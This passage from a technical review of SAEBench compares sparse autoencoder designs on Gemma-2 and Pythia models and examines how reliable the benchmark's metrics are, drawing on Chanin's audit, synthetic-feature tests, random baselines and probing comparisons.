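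The layer can matter as much as the width, and the best width may depend on the layer. Unlearning works best in early layers and scores close to zero at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, whatever the width. Probing scores are higher in later layers. In the beta results, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs were strictly worse at probing in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but results for layer 19 were mixed.

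### Dead latents and a reversed finding

In the December 2024 beta, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs. Karvonen and colleagues presented this as a prime example of why the field needed a benchmark, because developers had adopted designs that reconstructed better without noticing that absorption had become much worse.

For the January suite, SAEBench's developers replaced their ReLU training method, which followed Anthropic's original 2023 work, with one that Anthropic published in April 2024. The new ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The developers inspected the old ones and concluded that many of their latents had been dead. They do not explain how dead latents would reduce absorption, but if much of the dictionary never fires, fewer specific latents can absorb the general ones, and the SAE behaves like a narrower one. The old SAEs' low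 absorption was therefore probably a side effect of poor training.

Dead latents can also make an SAE's stated width misleading. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists the share of latents that fire on the evaluation text for JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of roughly 600. The share is 25.6% at a width of 4k, 7.0% at 16k and 1.7% at 65k. That is about 1,050, 1,150 and 1,100 live latents, so the widest dictionary has hardly more than the narrowest. Comparing widths at this L0 is therefore a poor test of what a larger dictionary can do.

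### Choosing an L0

No single L0 is best for every metric. Automated interpretability scores tend to be higher at low L0, when few latents are active. Reconstruction, RAVEL, TPP and absorption improve as L0 rises, and RAVEL and TPP do best above 400, well outside the usual range. SCR and k-sparse probing tend to peak at intermediate L0 values.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces the SAE to combine several concepts in one latent. A latent for "red triangle", for instance, replaces one for "red" and one for "triangle". It may be easy to describe, but nobody can use it to change the colour without affecting the shape. With a higher L0, the SAE is less likely to merge concepts, but a person has more latents to read for each token. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and think a large Matryoshka SAE in this range could do well on many tasks.

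Even the interpretability advantage of a low L0 may be smaller than the average score suggests. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured each latent's share of the total activation on an input in hundreds of SAEs, including SAEBench's. The ten latents that fired most often made up 7.8% of the total in the median SAE and more than 30% in some. Sparser SAEs tended to have more dominant latents. In some SAEs, the dominant latents were harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. SAEBench's interpretability test gives every sampled latent equal weight, so a few hard-to-interpret latents barely affect the score even if they account for much of the activation.

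The right choice depends on the purpose. Suppose a researcher wants to use SHIFT to stop a classifier from relying on gender, and will read the latents by hand. The latents need to be understandable, and a few of them should cover the concept. A 65k Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of around 80 is a sensible choice for Gemma-2-2B, because it is in the range where this design does best on SCR and absorption.

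If a researcher wants to run the model on the SAE's output while changing its predictions as little as possible, a higher L0 (the average number of active latents per token) helps more than a better design. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports that a 4k JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 626 raises the model's loss by only 0.007, while a ReLU SAE of the same width with an L0 of 122 raises it by 0.404. But the JumpReLU SAE would be a bad choice for a researcher who needs to sort through the active latents, because a typical token would have more than 600 of them.

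### Designs since the January suite

Matching Pursuit SAEs are the clearest example of good reconstruction alongside poor scores on other metrics. They pick the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what is left, rather than using a separate encoder. Their designers hoped this method would handle general and specific concepts better and so avoid absorption.

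In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) compared Matching Pursuit SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, all with 32k latents and the same training data. At L0 values of 85 and 265, Matching Pursuit reconstructed best and Matryoshka worst. Matryoshka did best on absorption, and Matching Pursuit did much worse than the other two. Matching Pursuit also did worse at probing with one latent and with 16. SCR and TPP were too slow to run because selecting each latent in a Matching Pursuit SAE takes as much computation as a standard SAE's whole encoding step. Chanin trained only a few SAEs and did not consider the analysis rigorous.

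Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) later found evidence of a cause in *SynthSAEBench*, using artificial activations built from known directions. When they made those directions overlap more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved, but its latents matched the true directions less well. It was apparently using the overlap to fit the activations without finding the concepts behind them.

Like Matryoshka SAEs, other methods trade slightly worse reconstruction for better latents. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) adds random masking to training, which raised probing scores at every sparsity tested and reduced absorption, but more masking worsened reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reuses a core of latents from earlier Matryoshka SAEs, freezes their encoder weights and trains the rest of a 65k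 dictionary. These SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several metrics, especially absorption and RAVEL, but automated interpretability fell sharply at the lowest L0 values.

*Aligned Training* (2026) reports better SCR than a standard baseline at every sparsity on Pythia-160M, the model on which Matryoshka had no such advantage. However, a gain on SCR alone is weak evidence because there are doubts about that metric. The *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* paper reports improvements mainly in reconstruction. At all three widths, its ReLU-based version had lower reconstruction error than a standard ReLU SAE with over 50% more active latents.

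BeFOND is the strongest recent competitor to Matryoshka. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested it on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Like Matching Pursuit, it has no encoder and works out the active latents in several steps. But while Matching Pursuit commits to one latent at a time, BeFOND updates all the latents together, so evidence for one can lower the estimate for another that overlaps with it.

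BeFOND did better than BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on k-sparse probing and RAVEL. Its scores kept improving from 16k to 524k latents, while the other designs' scores levelled off. At 524k latents, it matched Gemma Scope's probing scores after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope.

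## How far can the scores be trusted?

Large score differences between very different SAEs are usually real on most of SAEBench's metrics, but small differences between similar SAEs are often due to chance. Two of the metrics, SCR and TPP, may be poor measures of quality even when the difference is large. The main evidence is Chanin's May 2026 audit, which covers SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability, k-sparse probing and sae-probes, the larger probing test added later.

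### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin first ran each test five times on one 65k Gemma Scope SAE from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The SAE was the same every time, so any spread in its scores was noise from the test. From this spread, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs need to be before a single run of each is enough to tell them apart:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

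Here $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, and the $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. The factor $t$ is about 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. If two SAEs are equally good, their scores should differ by more than this threshold only 5% of the time.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
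|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| k-sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause score only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

If two SAEs score 0.72 and 0.74 on k-sparse probing with one latent, the gap of 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.035, so it doesn't show that the second SAE is better. The same gap on sae-probes would be five times the threshold. On TPP with 50 latents, an SAE would have to score about 0.18, almost double this one's score, to be reliably better.

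RAVEL's final score is the average of its cause and isolation scores. Those two scores each vary by about 0.02 between runs, but their average hardly changes, so runs that change the intended fact more often must also disturb the other facts more.

Averaging several runs of each test lowers the threshold. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives about 2.3 standard deviations, although the text of the audit gives 1.6. For TPP with 50 latents, 2.3 standard deviations is still 0.048, or half the mean score. The thresholds are only a guide, because the noise differed by up to a factor of two among the four SAEs Chanin tested, which came from three families of language models.

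### Scores during training

Chanin also trained new SAEs on the same layer and scored them at intervals during training. The first set had two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with L0 targets of 50 and 100. Each had a width of 32k and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Scores on both probing tests, automated interpretability and RAVEL rose over training. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test zeroed 50 or more latents. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting from 2 to 500 latents, and for both Matryoshka SAEs at 50 or more.

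Chanin may be too harsh on SCR in treating a falling score as a clear sign of a faulty metric, on the grounds that training should make an SAE better. Absorption tends to grow with training and moves part of a concept into other latents, so zeroing a fixed number of latents may remove less of the concept. With 20 latents zeroed, SCR fell for the BatchTopK SAEs but rose slightly for the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50, which fits this explanation. The falls at 50 latents and above fit it less well, because they affected the Matryoshka SAEs too.

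The SAEBench developers, Karvonen and colleagues, had done a smaller study of this kind, scoring 16k-latent TopK and ReLU SAEs at six points between 0 and 500 million training tokens. Many metrics reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and then improved slowly. They warned that small gains in a score could reflect large improvements in the latents, so longer training might be worthwhile.

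The two studies don't necessarily conflict. They used different designs and widths. Chanin also trained for three times as long and measured the trends only after the first 100 million tokens, when most of the early gains were over. At 20 latents, SCR fell by at most 0.07 per billion tokens. At that rate, it would drop by about 0.03 between 50 and 500 million tokens. That is roughly the smallest reliable difference for SCR, so the earlier study could easily have missed it.

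Chanin used the second set to test whether the metrics can distinguish nearly identical SAEs, which is what developers usually need when they adjust a design. The set had four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes the training used at each step. Chanin trained each version three times with different seeds, for 300 million tokens, to estimate how much of the variation in each score came from the version, the training seed, and fluctuations between checkpoints.

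Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the versions, meaning that the version accounted for more than 20% of the variation. Pure noise would reach that level less than once in a thousand tries. Four of the seven were basic statistics: three measures of reconstruction and the share of latents that were alive. The other three were sae-probes with one latent and with five, and RAVEL's final score. For k-sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%, so retraining the same SAE changed this score much more than changing the design did. The thresholds in the table leave out variation between seeds, so they are too low for comparing designs.

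Part of the problem may be that the four versions were about equally good. Ranking them by reconstruction error gave the same order for all three seeds, but better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean better latents. In the first set, where the SAEs were very different, the metrics ranked them much more similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the Matryoshka versions.

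The SAEBench developers recommend comparing designs at several L0 values, partly to guard against noise. This also helps with training noise, because each value needs its own training run. A design that leads at all of them is unlikely to owe its lead to one lucky seed, though more runs can't fix a metric that measures the wrong thing.

### Checking scores against known features

To find out whether a high score means a good SAE, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which replaces the language model with artificial activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built each activation from a list of 16,384 known features:

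$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i d_i + b$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $c_i$, which is zero when the feature is inactive. The term $b$ is a constant offset. The vectors have 768 entries, and about 34 features are active at a time. To make the data more realistic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made some features much more common than others and arranged 10,880 of the features in trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

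Because the features are known, researchers can measure an SAE's quality directly. For the decoder, they pair each latent's direction with a different true feature's direction, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and average the pairs' cosine similarities. For the encoder, they calculate an F1 score, which is high when each latent fires on all the activations that contain its feature and on few others.

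For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs and seven L0 values. Chanin also built artificial versions of k-sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so they can't be tested this way.

Probing did fairly well. With one latent, its scores for single features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with decoder quality. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 even though their decoder quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test could no longer distinguish better SAEs from worse ones.

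TPP with ten latents had almost no correlation with decoder quality (−0.03) and a negative correlation with encoder quality (−0.69). Its correlation with decoder quality was higher (0.42) on rarer features that the SAEs were too narrow to be expected to learn. This suggests that TPP was measuring something other than how well the SAEs had learned the features expected of them.

When SCR zeroed ten latents, its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with decoder quality, almost as high as probing. But Chanin tested a perfect SAE, which had the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and their exact strengths, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents to represent the unwanted cue. The test still zeroes ten, so most of those ten must represent other features, some of which the classifier may need. This could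 also explain why the correlation became negative when the test zeroed more latents, reaching −0.64 at 500.

Chanin calls ten latents the standard setting for SCR and TPP, whereas Karvonen and colleagues based their main results on 20. The choice makes little difference for TPP. At 20 latents, the TPP score rose with training for three of the four SAEs. But its mean on the Gemma Scope SAE was 0.045, which is less than the smallest difference that would be reliable, about 0.063.

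The case against SCR is weaker at the published setting of 20 latents. Reseed noise was only 3% of the score, and in a smaller group of the artificial SAEs, SCR still correlated positively with decoder quality. Although scores for BatchTopK SAEs still fell during training, Chanin's advice to avoid both metrics is easier to justify for TPP than for SCR at this setting.

SynthSAEBench also checks SAEBench's main finding without relying on either metric. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design with five seeds at each L0 value. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the known features best, with an F1 score that peaked at about 0.88, despite reconstructing poorly. This supports the SAEBench result, but the artificial features form hierarchies, which the Matryoshka loss is designed for. At very low L0, the Matryoshka SAEs had many dead latents and a smaller lead.

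SAEs can perform very differently on other artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) packed 3,200 independent features into vectors with only 100 entries, so the directions overlapped much more. When some features were far more common than others, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. All four still explained 71% of the variance. Matryoshka had no clear advantage on this data, which had no hierarchy.

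### Damaged and random SAEs

Another way to check a metric is to break an SAE on purpose and see whether its score drops, as Chanin did with a 16k Gemma Scope SAE. In one version, Chanin shuffled the decoder, so that each latent fired on the same text as before but added another latent's direction. Another version had random weights and about the same L0 as the original. Chanin used fewer datasets and latents than usual to save computing time, so the scores are comparable only with each other.

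| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made the SAE useless for reconstructing or editing activations, but it left the probing and interpretability scores unchanged. These scores depend only on when latents fire, so they test only the encoder. A researcher who wants to use latents to change a model's behaviour needs a metric that also depends on the decoder. The SCR and RAVEL scores clearly dropped after the shuffle, but the TPP score dropped by only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the original SAE's scores.

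Random weights lowered every score, but the probing scores stayed near 0.74. Someone who didn't know this baseline might mistake such an SAE for a weak but working one.

Korznikov and colleagues used a less drastic kind of randomness. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but kept part of each one at or near its random starting values. One version had a fixed decoder and another a fixed encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the average results over three seeds were:

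| Version | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Restricted decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features, which is well supported. They also conclude that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs, but that claim is too strong. Across the designs, layers and models they tested, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

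The baselines are also only partly random. The one with a fixed decoder still has a trained encoder, and probing tests only the encoder. On RAVEL, which depends on the decoder, this baseline did much worse than a trained SAE. When the encoder was fixed instead, the probing score was about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from single entries of the raw activation vector. The restricted decoder, which matched the trained SAE on RAVEL, can still learn a good deal, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

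RAVEL also worked less well at layer 19, where the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit that changes nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which averages to 0.5, so RAVEL is probably not very informative about SAEs at that layer.

Karvonen and colleagues had randomised the language model instead of the SAE, training TopK SAEs with 16k latents on Pythia-1B and on a copy with its initial random weights. The SAEs for the real model did much better on k-sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. On TPP, the SAEs for the random model scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading this as a fault in TPP, which measures changes in probe accuracy, because the random model's probes were less accurate to begin with. The result does show that comparing TPP scores across language models can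 be misleading.

### Simpler methods that do better

Even a reliable score wouldn't show that SAEs are useful, because an SAE that beats other SAEs may still do worse than a simpler method. SAEBench's developers acknowledge that this happens on several of its tasks. In the most thorough comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B. Some probes used latents from Gemma Scope SAEs, and others used the raw activations with logistic regression and four other standard methods.

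*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing* tested whether adding SAE probes to the standard methods improves performance. For each dataset, the study chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Under normal conditions, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when training data were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

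SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because it did not fire on the French phrase.

These tests favour methods that learn from labels, and one reason to use an SAE is to find things nobody has labelled. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for this advantage. A latent that fired on ungrammatical text led them to discover many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but they later found that logistic regression could reveal the same errors. They note that SAEs may still be useful for other tasks.

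They also tested the 16k SAEs that SAEBench's developers had trained on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The designs also differed only slightly on SAEBench's own probing test.

SAEs also score lower than supervised probes on SynthSAEBench, where every label is correct and every feature is a single direction. Logistic regression reached an F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. So noisy labels and unusual features in real language models can't be the only reasons SAEs do worse.

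The 113 datasets became the basis of sae-probes. It uses far more data than SAEBench's original probing test, and it uses cross-validation to set each probe's regularisation, a penalty that limits overfitting. Chanin found it the most reliable metric in the audit and recommends similar changes to the other metrics. It still can't detect a faulty decoder, and it distinguished between the similar Matryoshka SAEs only at some settings.

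### Limits of the audit

Chanin trained all of the audit's language-model SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The set with different designs had one training seed per SAE. The Matryoshka set had three, the minimum for separating training noise from real differences. The results on known features come mainly from one artificial model. In three variations of it, SCR's correlation with decoder quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but each variation had five trained SAEs, too few for a precise estimate.

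The audit also leaves out the absorption test, because that test diagnoses one particular failure, and the unlearning test, because Chanin considers it a test for chat models. The audit therefore provides no evidence for or against Matryoshka's lead on absorption.
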